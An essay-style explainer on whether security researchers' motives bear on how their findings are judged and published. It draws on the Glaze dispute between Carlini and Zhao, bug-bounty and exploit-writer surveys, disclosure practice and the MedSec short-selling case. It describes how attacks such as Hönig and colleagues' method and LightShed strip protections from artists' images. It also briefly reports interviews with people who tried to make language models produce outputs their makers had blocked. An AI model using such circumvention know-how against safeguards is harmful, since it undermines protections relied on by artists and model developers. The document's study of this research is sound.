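# Do a researcher's motives for attacking systems matter to how security findings are judged and published?

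## Attack research and the dispute over Glaze

Attack research is an ordinary part of computer security in which people look for ways to make a system fail or to misuse it, and report what they find. The people who build a cipher or a payment system are badly placed to judge how secure it is, so outsiders try to break it. Some want to protect the public, while others want money or a reputation, have a grudge, or like puzzles. Researchers disagree about how much these motives should count when they judge an attack or decide how to publish it.

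That disagreement became public in June 2024 in a dispute over a program called Glaze, which alters artists' pictures so that AI models have trouble imitating their style. Ben Zhao, a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago, leads the group that makes it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that Glaze and two similar programs did not reliably prevent imitation. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's four authors, had broken several earlier defences from Zhao's group. A week later, in *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) answered messages in which, by his account, Zhao had questioned whether Carlini cared about improving security at all.

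### What Glaze does

Glaze grew out of an online meeting of illustrators in late 2022. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) recounts that one of them, Greg Rutkowski, had searched for his name and found pictures he had never made. Zhao attended and offered his laboratory's help, and the group released Glaze four months later, in March 2023. By March 2025, people had downloaded it more than five million times.

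The group wanted to stop style mimicry. A mimic collects an artist's pictures, trains an existing image generator further on them, and then asks it for new pictures in the same style. Before posting a picture, the artist can run it through Glaze, which interferes with this training by making small changes to the pixels. The picture looks much the same to people, but a model that trains on it picks up features of a quite different style. In the group's example, a model might treat a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

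Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, who are members of Zhao's group, write this as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta)-E(\Omega(x,T))\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)<p$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *δ* is the change that Glaze makes to it, and *T* is a target style unlike the artist's own. Ω(*x*,*T*) is the version of the picture that a style-transfer program produces in that style. *E* converts a picture into the numerical features that an image generator works with. Glaze looks for the change that brings the altered picture's features as close as possible to those of the restyled version. LPIPS estimates how different the original and altered pictures look to people, and this estimate must stay below the limit *p*. A lower limit keeps the picture cleaner but leaves less room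 for protection.

On its page about Glaze, the group warns that the program is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose pictures that artists had already protected. The program is free, but the group keeps the source code closed to make it harder to design an attack against Glaze in particular.

### What Hönig and colleagues found

The other two programs in the study were Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Hönig and colleagues tried several ways of processing a protected picture before training a model on it, including off-the-shelf techniques, and then asked people to compare the results.

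For each of ten artists, the researchers trained an image generator to imitate the artist's style from unprotected pictures, and separately from pictures that one of the programs had protected and the researchers had then processed. They gave both versions the same ten prompts, giving a hundred combinations of artist and prompt for each program. Five annotators compared each imitation made from protected art with one made from unprotected art, and the score is the share of judgements that favoured the one made from protected art.

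An attacker needs a score of only 50% on this measure, because annotators who cannot tell the two imitations apart will pick at random. A score near zero would mean that the protection had held, since almost everyone would prefer the imitation made from unprotected art. The best single method had a median score above 40% against each of the three programs, which means that roughly two annotators in five preferred the imitation made from protected art. That is short of 50%, and a median can hide artists for whom the method did badly. But an artist who uses Glaze wants the imitation to look plainly wrong, and one that wins two comparisons in five does not.

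The most obvious weakness in the design is probably that the annotators were not artists. Six months earlier, in a reply to a previous attack on Glaze called IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues in Zhao's group wrote that the average crowd worker often lacks the expertise to judge whether an imitation succeeds. They also conceded that professional artists can be prohibitively expensive to recruit, and that automatic measures are poor because software that sorts pictures by genre will classify even a very bad cubist painting as cubist.

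How much this weakens the result depends on the harm in question. An illustrator would probably notice faults that a crowd worker misses. But clients and casual buyers may miss them too, and if they accept the imitation, the artist loses the commission. Expert judgement matters more if the concern is the artist's standing among other artists. Hönig and colleagues revised the paper in February 2025, and it appeared that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

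### Carlini's essay and the Glaze team's note

Someone had forwarded Carlini messages that Zhao had written about him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. The source for these messages is Carlini's own essay, so the man they accuse chose which ones to include. Carlini says that Zhao really does believe Carlini doesn't care about improving security, and that Zhao had said much the same the year before.

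Carlini concedes that he studies attacks because he finds them interesting and exciting, not out of a fundamental desire to do good. He writes that people who do act from that desire, such as public defenders and those who care for the elderly, "are better people than you or me". Later he writes, "I mainly attack systems because it's fun."

His other reason, which he gives more weight as the essay goes on, is that the work is important, because nobody can fix a fault until someone has shown that it exists. He argues that a person who finds a subject both interesting and important will get far more done than one who has to force himself. He also says he spends a lot of time trying to limit the damage his work could do. On Glaze, he argued that publishing early protected artists, because no later update can protect pictures they have already released.

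Carlini was defending himself, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution. But the remark about fun did not help his case, so he had no obvious reason to make it up.

The Glaze team's public note on the paper differs greatly in tone from the quarrel that Carlini describes. The team thanked the authors for testing Glaze rigorously and for responsibly disclosing the attack before publishing it. It tried the method and confirmed part of the result, finding a significant effect on the protection in version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method often damages the picture along with the protection, especially in faces, textured work and high-contrast work. These first tests used the team's own reconstruction of the method. After the authors shared their code, the team added an update acknowledging that the code produced better pictures than the reconstruction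 had.

The team released a new version, Glaze 2.1, with the note. It says this version gives stronger protection than earlier ones, though the effect of the attack still varies a good deal between styles and artists. The evidence in the note consists of sample pictures, which show what kind of damage the method does but cannot replace a count of human judgements. The team itself wrote that no single test could capture the whole effect.

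The deeper disagreement was about what to conclude. Hönig and colleagues wrote that the programs provide only "a false sense of security". The Glaze team took the paper to mean that nobody should release a protective tool that might one day fail, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. It disagreed, replying that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are also imperfect and people are right to use them. In the team's view, most artists understand that the contest is continuing and will treat their pictures again when an update appears.

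The dispute over Glaze is about artists as much as software. An artist who would post her pictures anyway loses little by protecting them imperfectly, only some time and some visible traces in areas of flat colour. An artist who posts them only because she trusts Glaze is worse off when it fails than if it had never existed. Scientific American spoke to an artist, Zakuga, who intended to keep using Glaze for as long as she could and called it and a companion program "the best solution we have now". She does not seem to think they guarantee protection, but she is only one artist, and there have been millions of downloads.

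In the note, Zhao's own team thanked Carlini and his co-authors, confirmed some of their results and disputed their conclusion without mentioning anyone's motives.

### LightShed, and where the tools stand in 2026

Zhao's group released a companion program, Nightshade, in early 2024. Glaze hinders imitation of one artist, while Nightshade is designed to damage models that train on pictures without permission. If a model trains on enough treated pictures of cats, it starts to produce chairs instead. The people who build defences for artists have therefore also built an attack, which makes it hard to divide the two camps into attackers and protectors.

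*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes a method that recognises protected pictures and removes the protection. The method correctly flagged 99.98% of the pictures that Nightshade had treated and raised no false alarms on untreated ones. The paper reports that it is also effective against Glaze, but these detection figures are only for Nightshade.

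These researchers presented their work very differently from how Carlini presented his. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, reported that they had developed LightShed as an urgent call for better tools, not as an attack on the existing ones. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a co-author at the Technical University of Darmstadt, spoke of supporting the artistic community. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* presents the work as a wake-up call. The LightShed team releases its code only on request and only for research.

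Both groups' results mean much the same for artists whose pictures are already online, which is that someone who wants to train on those pictures may be able to. Yet one paper has an author who says he breaks things mainly for fun, and the other comes from people who say they want to help artists. This is not a controlled comparison, because the methods differ and university press offices have their own reasons for using warm language. But a reader who saw only the results could not have guessed which researchers professed which motive.

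Work on such attacks has continued. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that *LightShed* succeeds across several families of protection. The paper takes this as a sign that the protective changes are too regular, and looks for less predictable ones. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) claims that readily available models are enough to defeat these protections. Its case studies include LightShed and the method of Hönig and colleagues.

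Zhao's group still maintains Glaze. In September 2026, the Glaze home page offered version 2.2 for Windows and advertised support for newer graphics cards. In July 2026, the group's page explaining Glaze listed two known attacks, IMPRESS and the one from June 2024. It did not list LightShed, which had been presented almost a year earlier, so an artist who relied on that page to learn the risks would not have learned about LightShed.

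### How researchers disclose what they find

When the Glaze team gave thanks for responsible disclosure, it was referring to a custom that security researchers developed for ordinary software. Willison (2026) described a case from October 2026 on his weblog, involving PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The case shows how the custom works and how it can go wrong.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could use to cause harm or gain access, and an exploit is a working method or program for using it. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and the danger to users rises sharply when someone does. PHP had two serious vulnerabilities, either of which could let an outsider run commands on somebody else's server, and exploits were circulating the night before the fix came out.

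The people handling the two vulnerabilities were following coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a system first and publishing after an agreed or stated delay. The delay gives the maker time to prepare a fix while few others know a vulnerability exists. But on 20 October the reference numbers of the two vulnerabilities leaked onto online forums, and site owners had to hurry to update.

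The alternative is full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a vulnerability without waiting for a fix. If the people who found the PHP vulnerabilities had done that, both site owners and potential attackers would have known about the danger immediately, and the owners could have taken precautions, such as switching off a service.

Coordinated disclosure, which many researchers still call responsible disclosure, is now effectively a requirement for academic security papers that find vulnerabilities, according to *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026). But in the paper's sample of 19 privacy papers and 23 security papers, only 4 of the privacy papers reported disclosure.

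The Glaze paper falls between the two practices. Carlini and his co-authors showed a draft to Zhao's group, which makes Glaze, before publishing. But Carlini says the purpose was to let the group check the paper for errors, and that he saw no sense in waiting for a patch. The Glaze team still called this responsible disclosure.

### Four questions inside one accusation

Suppose that Zhao's complaint, as Carlini reports it, is right, and that Carlini does not care whether security improves. This could bear on four separate questions: whether the finding is true, whether the research was permissible, what credit or blame the researcher deserves, and when and how to publish. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, someone who breaks into a stranger's server out of real concern for its users may report a true finding carefully and still have had no right to break in.

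Whether Glaze resists a given attack depends on the pictures, the models and the people who judge the pictures, not on the attacker's motives. Zhao's group showed how to contest such a claim in its reply to IMPRESS. Shan and colleagues pointed out that the attackers had tested mainly on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles image generators already knew, rather than on the living artists who need protection. They ran the attackers' code on work by two living artists, found that the attack did much worse, and thanked the attackers for the code. A bad motive might be a reason to check a result more carefully. So might a conflict of interest, which is a stake in the result that could bias a researcher's work or report. The makers of a defence have a stake in its reputation, just as attackers have a stake in breaking it.

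Permissibility concerns whether an act may be done, not what it shows about the person who does it. For the Glaze study, the relevant questions are about the imitation of artists' styles, the risk that others would copy the method, and the law. In 2023, Shan and colleagues asked whether the American ban on circumventing technical protection of copyrighted work might cover attempts to remove Glaze, but they left the question open. A researcher's purpose may matter to some of these questions, but purpose here is closer to intention (what a person means to bring about) than to motive (what moves a person to act).

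The complaint is much stronger as a claim about credit and blame. Philosophers use the term "moral worth" for the credit a person earns by doing the right thing, which depends on why they did it. Carlini seems to accept something similar when he ranks public defenders above puzzle-solvers, but he disputes that enjoying the work means not caring about its effects. Zhao's group says on its Glaze page that it wants to discover things and do some good through them, and that it has no interest in profit. If this is true, one may well admire Zhao's reasons more than Carlini's, but those reasons don't affect how hard Glaze is to bypass.

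Carlini consistently says he attacks systems because he loves puzzles, so that motive cannot explain why he kept quiet about one vulnerability and hurried to publish another. He recalls finding a severe vulnerability in Berkeley's enrolment system as a first-year student there. The people who built the system were long gone, and nobody was left to repair it. Students had to keep using it, so a public warning would have put all of them at risk and helped none of them. He kept quiet for four years. With Glaze, he wanted the paper out as early as possible.

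## What motives are, and what researchers say theirs are

A motive is what moves a person to act, and an intention is what the person means to bring about. In ordinary speech people often don't distinguish the two, because "why did you do that?" can be a question about either. Somebody who reports a vulnerability might answer "because I was bored" or "so that the company would fix it", and both answers could be true of the same report.

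In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that a person who saves someone from drowning does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. The clergyman John Llewelyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out only so that he can torture him. Davies thought the motive obviously mattered to whether that rescue was right.

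Mill replied in a note that the tyrant and the ordinary rescuer differ in their acts as well as their motives, because the tyrant pulls the man out of the water as the first step in torturing him. Mill defined intention as what a person wills to do, and motive as the feeling that makes him will it. He thought that if a different motive doesn't change the act, it doesn't change the act's morality either, though it may greatly change our opinion of the person. One can accept his distinction between intention and motive without accepting that conclusion about morality.

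### Five reports of one flaw

Suppose five people independently find the same flaw, one that lets strangers read patients' appointments in a clinic's booking system. Each sends the same email to the company that makes the system, describing the flaw and offering to answer questions. One is a student who wanted to know how the system worked. Another is a freelancer who wants the reward the company advertises. The others are a conference speaker who wants the credit, a former employee who still resents being sacked, and a nurse who worries about her patients.

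All five give the company the same information and the same chance to repair the flaw. Their motives and intentions overlap somewhat, since the freelancer also intends to get paid and the former employee may hope his old manager will be embarrassed. But none of them plans to do anything beyond sending the report and answering questions.

If the freelancer also threatens to publish the flaw unless the company pays ten times the advertised reward, he is extorting the company, even though his motive is still money and his description of the flaw is the same. It would also be extortion if the nurse, out of concern for others, threatened to publish unless the company gave the money to a patients' charity.

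In a harder version, the freelancer sends the polite report on Monday and plans to make his threat on Thursday. On Monday the company cannot tell his email from the other four. By Mill's reasoning, that email is already the first step of an extortion. But if he loses his nerve on Wednesday, the company has only received a useful report. It is not obvious whether he did something different from the others on Monday or did the same thing with a bad plan in mind. Either way, an intention like his usually becomes known when the person acts on it, whereas a motive may never become known.

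### The declared aim of a project

A research project also has a declared aim, the publicly stated purpose of the work. In the Glaze paper's ethics statement, the aim is to help artists, which is compatible with Carlini attacking systems mainly for fun. A declared aim is closer to a shared intention than to a motive, and co-authors can share an intention for different reasons.

Readers can judge whether the paper served its aim by checking whether it tested programs that artists use and whether it told artists something they needed to know. But they can't tell from the paper whether Carlini was enjoying himself.

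His own account suggests that he is motivated not only by the fun of solving puzzles but also by a sense that somebody has to do the job, and perhaps by pay. He says that few other people want to do this work, and claims to have co-written more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than the rest of the field combined. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. In the early 2010s he also found and reported about a hundred vulnerabilities in web applications, sometimes perhaps for a reward.

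### White hats and black hats

Security people often sort hackers into white hats and black hats. In common use, a white hat has permission to attack systems and does so to make them safer, while a black hat attacks without permission, for gain or to cause harm. Each label therefore makes a claim about both the person's motives and whether they have permission.

The labels work well enough when permission and good motives go together, but they often don't. A tester may despise the client and care only about the fee, yet stay within the contract. Most people would still call that tester a white hat. Someone who breaks into a stranger's server may mean well but lack permission. People sometimes use "grey hat" for such cases, but readers can't tell from the term whether the permission or the good motive is missing.

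### What bug hunters say they want

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list the benefits of bug bounties and other things that affected their choices. They then asked 159 hunters to rate the importance of the resulting factors, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

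The hunters gave their ratings on a seven-point scale. Averaging these would assume that the step from "moderately" to "very" important is as large as the step from "very" to "extremely". To avoid this, the researchers looked only at which of two factors a person had rated higher, and estimated a worth π for each factor from all the comparisons. The modelled probability that a hunter prefers factor *j* to factor *k* is:

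$$p(j > k)=\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j+\pi_k}$$

These are the results for the benefits of bug hunting:

| Benefit | Listed it unprompted (of 56) | Worth (π) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment or challenge | 20 | 0.140 |
| Legal safe harbour | 4 | 0.118 |
| Flexible work | 16 | 0.095 |
| Career | 11 | 0.091 |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 |
| Altruism | 5 | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 |
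| Non-monetary rewards, such as merchandise | 4 | 0.013 |

By this formula, a hunter would rank money above altruism about three times in four, but above learning only 53% of the time. It is not surprising that people who chose work that offers money rank it first, but most of them do not earn much. Of the 115 people in the rating survey who gave their yearly income from bounties, 90 reported less than $30,000. That amount buys more in some countries than in others, and South Asia was the most common region of residence.

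Hunters rated reputation much lower than the researchers expected from earlier work. Nearly three times as many hunters listed reputation unprompted as listed altruism, yet they rated altruism higher. People may find it easier to rate helping others as important than to admit that they want admiration. Hunters may also think of reputation readily because the bounty platforms award points for it, yet not care very much about the points.

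The survey asked about benefits, which are not quite the same as motives. One benefit, legal safe harbour, is a company's commitment not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. It removes a reason to stay away, but it probably doesn't make anyone want to look for vulnerabilities.

Eight of the 24 people interviewed had motives that mattered more to them than money. One sometimes looked for programmes that paid nothing, because vulnerabilities were easier to find there. Another would report a vulnerability with or without payment, because they wanted to make companies secure. Someone who knew only that both worked without pay could easily mistake the first for an altruist.

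### People who attack language models

Bounty hunters have joined a market, but for *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed people who were attacking AI before there was much of one. They conducted 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were trying to make large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produce things that the models' makers had tried to prevent. The researchers approached the people who were most active in online discussions and asked each of them to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, a game designer and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm.

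More than 14 of the 28 participants did this in their own time because they enjoyed it or were curious. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" The researchers largely avoided exact counts because they wanted to map people's reasons, not measure how common each one was.

Many participants were also worried about harm. One wanted the head of OpenAI to understand that his company's controls would fail against a clever opponent. Others mentioned online attention or their careers, and one wanted to be hired to attack systems. One person could have several of these reasons.

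Inie and colleagues define this activity, which they call red teaming, as non-malicious. They looked for participants among people who shared their attacks openly, so they would have missed criminals who kept quiet. The participants said they had no interest in doing harm, but the researchers acknowledge that people are unlikely to reveal illegal activity in an interview. The study is therefore good evidence about that community, but it can't show that people who attack language models generally mean well.

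Red teaming has since become standard practice in parts of industry, government and academia. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who make or reuse collections of prompts for testing models. The practitioners' motivations ranged from observing the attacks people use in the wild to filling technical or regulatory gaps. These reasons for making a dataset are closer to declared aims than to personal motives. An engineer could build such a dataset out of curiosity, or because a manager asked for it.

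### Exploit writers whose reasons changed

Votipka and colleagues compared white-hat hackers with software testers in 2018 and found that the two groups differed in motivation, knowledge and access, according to Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* Their newer study covers a narrower group, people who write exploits to prove that a vulnerability is real. They interviewed 16 such people, all men, in several parts of the world.

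A single label fits one participant poorly, because a questionnaire would have categorized him differently depending on the year he answered it. Early on, he found a vulnerability in Facebook's chat feature and used it for his own purposes for about two months before Facebook fixed it. He also used to sell exploits, and he says that ego plays a role in writing them. When he reported a problem to Microsoft and felt that the company did not care, he put his exploit online, and a fix arrived three days later. He no longer sells exploits and now considers reporting his findings publicly, partly because it might lead to a job at a company like Facebook.

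His quarrel with Microsoft also shows that a grievance can begin during reporting. Al Alsadi and colleagues go further and conclude that how exploit writers disclose depends mainly on how responsive the maker is. Sixteen interviews are limited evidence for such a broad claim, although several participants described changing their approach after a maker ignored or dismissed them.

Another participant said that the most fun is in writing an exploit that is ready for use in a real attack, but he waits a year or two, until the fixes are in place, before he publishes it. Enjoyment may still influence what people build. The researchers use the term "motivational ambivalence" for their finding that pride in technical skill leads people to do thorough work but also draws them towards more dangerous exploits.

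### How far to trust these answers

All of these studies depend heavily on what people say about themselves. Al Alsadi and colleagues compared many participants' claims with public records, and some participants demonstrated their exploits on screen. These checks make it less likely that anyone invented their achievements, but they don't verify motives, because no public record shows why a person wrote an exploit.

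Researchers can try to infer motives from behaviour. Akgul and colleagues describe earlier work that linked hunters' choice of programme to the expected reward and the programme's age. But the same behaviour can fit more than one motive. A hunter who moves to a new programme may want easy money or a system that nobody else has examined.

The results also depend on who takes part. *To report or not to report?*, for example, is a survey of 196 people in the United States who had reported at least one vulnerability in the previous two years. Those who believed they could act, and that acting would help, had stronger intentions to act. Fear and the drawbacks of acting had no significant influence.

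In an older survey, from 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found that 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a maker. This seems to contradict the other survey, but both results can be true, because researchers who stayed silent for fear of the law would not have qualified for the other survey. The working group also found that only 15% of researchers expected a bounty, so bounty hunters do not represent everyone who reports vulnerabilities.

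People tend to give answers that make them look good, and what looks good depends on the audience. Concern for the public looks good in an ethics statement, but people who break software for pleasure may be more impressed by "I did it for fun" than by an earnest speech about safety. A researcher who claims to have acted for fun is therefore not necessarily more honest than one who claims to have acted for the public good.

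A sincere account of one's own motives can still be mistaken. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that even the most searching self-examination cannot make a person certain that they acted from duty alone, because hidden self-interest may always have played a part. If that is right, Carlini cannot be sure that he has described his own motives correctly. Zhao, who accused him of not caring about security, was in an even worse position to know them.

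Kant doubted that we can be certain about motives, but weaker evidence can still be useful. If someone says she reports vulnerabilities for the money, and she stops when the payments stop, it is reasonable to believe her. But such evidence takes time to collect, and a company that receives a report from a stranger has to answer it right away.

### Presuming that the reporter means well

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and makers coordinate disclosure, gives advice for this situation. Its guide recommends assuming that anyone who has taken the trouble to report a vulnerability is probably benevolent and sincerely wants to reduce the risk. The guide accepts that reporters may have secondary motives too, and borrows a list of five from I Am the Cavalry, a volunteer security group:

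- *Protect*: they want to make the world safer.
- *Puzzle*: they tinker out of curiosity.
- *Prestige*: they want pride or recognition.
- *Profit*: they want to earn money.
- *Politics*: they support or oppose a cause.

This covers most of the people who wrote to the clinic's supplier, but not the former employee, since a grudge against an old employer is not really a political cause.

The guide's presumption is doubtful as a description of researchers' motives. Bounty hunters rated altruism eighth out of ten benefits, so for many of them concern for others may be secondary. But the advice can still be useful. CERT/CC worries that bad feeling about a reporter's motives will build up and affect how the maker writes to them. In the 2016 survey, 70% of researchers expected regular communication about their report, and those who gave up on coordinated disclosure often said it was because their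 expectations weren't met. A company that treats an honest reporter as a suspect may lose the chance to fix the problem before the public hears of it.

Under the guide, no one has to keep presuming a researcher's good faith when there is evidence against it. That evidence will usually concern what the researcher plans to do, such as a demand for money backed by a threat. A company that receives the freelancer's threat can stop presuming that he means well without knowing why he wants the money.

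## Does motive bear on whether a finding is true?

A researcher's motive doesn't affect whether a finding is true. Suppose a former employee reports out of resentment that a clinic's booking system lets strangers read patients' appointments, and a nurse reports the same flaw out of worry. They are making the same claim about the same software, so they are both right or both wrong. If the flaw is real and the company deletes the former employee's email because he has a grudge, strangers can still read the appointments.

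Philosophers call this kind of mistake the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the collection *Bad Arguments*, describes it as judging whether a claim is true solely by where the claim came from. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that the dream is not evidence for or against the ring, and that chemists had to test the idea.

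People can be too quick to accuse others of the genetic fallacy. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* defines it as an error that a critic commits only when a claim's origin is irrelevant to the claim. A document's having come from a known forger is a good reason to doubt it, although the document may still be real. A researcher's motive cannot make a finding true or false, but it may give readers some reason to believe or doubt the finding when they have little other evidence.

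### Findings without a motive

A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to software and records the ones that make it crash. It has no motive, but engineers still act on what it finds because they can run the same input and watch the software crash. If a finding needed a good motive behind it, engineers would have to throw all of these results away.

Fuzzer results can also be misleading. Many crashes have the same cause, some are harmless, and a few come from a badly built test. An engineer who has used a fuzzer for a year knows roughly how often its alarms matter and trusts it accordingly. It is sensible to judge a claim by its source in this way. When the source is a person, motive can be one clue to how often that person's reports are right.

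### Merton on disinterestedness

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how science copes with mixed motives in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which set out four norms that he thought scientists shared. One of them, universalism, requires scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria "whatever their source", so a researcher's nationality, religion or personal qualities do not count. He noted that scientists on both sides of the First World War had broken this norm. One French author accused the German scientists Ehrlich and Weismann of typically German frauds. Merton thought that even such attacks presupposed the norm, because only people who believe in judging claims impartially consider bias a disgrace.

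Merton said that disinterestedness, another of the four norms, was not the same as altruism. Scientists might act from curiosity, a passion for knowledge or concern for humanity, but he thought "institutional control of a wide range of motives" set them apart, rather than any special motive. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, also reads him as describing a feature of the institution, not a trait of individual scientists.

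Merton saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He thought fraud was rare in science because other experts could check the results, which made cheating unlikely to succeed. His confidence that fraud hardly ever happened looks too optimistic today. But he also recognized that this safeguard fails when an expert speaks mainly to laypeople who cannot check what they hear.

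By this standard, Carlini's admission that he attacks systems for fun gives little reason to doubt the Glaze paper. He and his co-authors gave their code to the Glaze team, who had a strong reason to look for mistakes and still confirmed part of the result. An expert who takes a finding to investors or journalists first may be just as honest, but investors and journalists can't run the code to check it.

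### When nobody has checked yet

Checking a finding takes time, and most readers will never do it themselves. Until somebody does, it can be reasonable to trust the finding less if the person reporting it gains from being believed.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a product has a certain flaw. A neutral researcher who examines it will report the flaw with probability 0.8 if it exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. A researcher who profits from bad news will report it with probability 0.9 if it exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. Writing *F* for the flaw and *R* for a report of it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the flaw exists once the report has arrived:

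$$P(F\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(R\mid F)\,P(F)+P(R\mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}$$

For the interested researcher this is 0.27 divided by 0.48, or 0.56. For the neutral one it is 0.24 divided by 0.275, or 0.87.

Then somebody else tries to reproduce the finding. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 if the flaw exists and 0.01 if it doesn't.

| Probability that the flaw exists | Neutral researcher | Interested researcher |
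|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After the report | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| After the report and a successful reproduction | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| After the report and a failed reproduction | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The interested researcher's report still nearly doubles the probability of a flaw, so a company would be wrong to ignore it. This researcher is also slightly better at catching real flaws, perhaps because money makes people work harder. The report is weaker evidence only because this researcher raises more false alarms. After a successful reproduction, the gap between the two researchers shrinks from 31 percentage points to less than one.

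The calculation assumes that the team reproducing the finding is independent. If that team shares the interested researcher's stake, and would claim success with probability 0.3 when there is no flaw, the researcher's figure rises only to 0.80.

The example also assumes that somebody knows the false-alarm rates. A company that receives an email from a stranger doesn't know them, and a manager who already dislikes the sender will be tempted to guess high. Conflicts of interest are usually more helpful here than motives, because a reader can often find out who owns shares in what or who paid for a study, but it is much harder to tell whether a researcher cares about the public.

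### Sponsorship in medical research

Medical researchers have measured how findings vary with who pays for them. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did. Industry-sponsored studies were also more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the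 estimate was too imprecise to show a difference either way.

Lundh and colleagues did not find that the industry studies were worse on the usual checks of method. The industry studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was an industry bias the standard checks could not explain. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor could produce such a bias, including the choice of question, selective reporting of good results and "spin" in the conclusions. Companies may also run more trials of products they already expect to succeed, which would explain some of the difference without any distortion.

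Drug trials are only partly comparable to security findings. A drug trial estimates an average effect across many patients, and repeating it can take years. A person who reports a vulnerability claims that there is at least one way to break a system. One working demonstration proves this, even if the demonstrator is greedy, and another expert can sometimes repeat it in an afternoon.

Other security claims are much more like the conclusion of a drug trial, such as estimates of how likely an attack is, how much skill it would take and how badly it would hurt people. These estimates depend partly on researchers' judgement, which leaves more room for their interests to influence the results. Makers who claim that their own products are safe may be most like drug companies, since they choose which attacks to test, and no number of failed attacks can prove that every attack will fail.

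### MedSec and Muddy Waters

A 2016 dispute over heart devices involved both kinds of claim. St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota company, made pacemakers, which keep the heart beating at a suitable rate, and implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. A transmitter in the patient's home, called Merlin@home, collected data from the implant and sent it to the patient's doctors.

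MedSec, a security firm, examined heart devices from several major makers. According to *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem* (Newmarker, 2016), MedSec's researchers were stunned by how little security they found in St. Jude's devices. MedSec then contacted Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short-selling, or betting that a company's share price will fall. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude and agreed to give MedSec a share of the profits.

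Muddy Waters wrote in its report of 25 August 2016 that it had seen demonstrations of two kinds of attack. A "crash" attack made a device malfunction, apparently by pacing at a dangerous rate, and another drained the battery. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Muddy Waters claimed that even low-level hackers could carry out both.

In the report, Muddy Waters also told investors that it saw "a strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose close to half of its revenue for about two years. The affected products had brought in 46% of the company's revenue in 2015. Muddy Waters thought that regulators might recall them, and should, and that repairs would take at least two years. Fierce Biotech (2016) reproduced a tweet from the same day in which the firm announced both its bet and the revenue forecast.

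The shares fell by as much as 10% that day. Pressman (2016), in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*, noted that the two firms had disclosed their financial arrangement, but that the arrangement was highly unusual because researchers normally approach the maker first. St. Jude replied that the report relied on outdated software and showed a basic lack of understanding of medical devices.

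St. Jude also had a large stake, because Abbott Laboratories was buying the company for $25 billion. Anyone who discounted the accusation because Muddy Waters stood to gain should also have discounted St. Jude's denial.

### What the Michigan researchers tested

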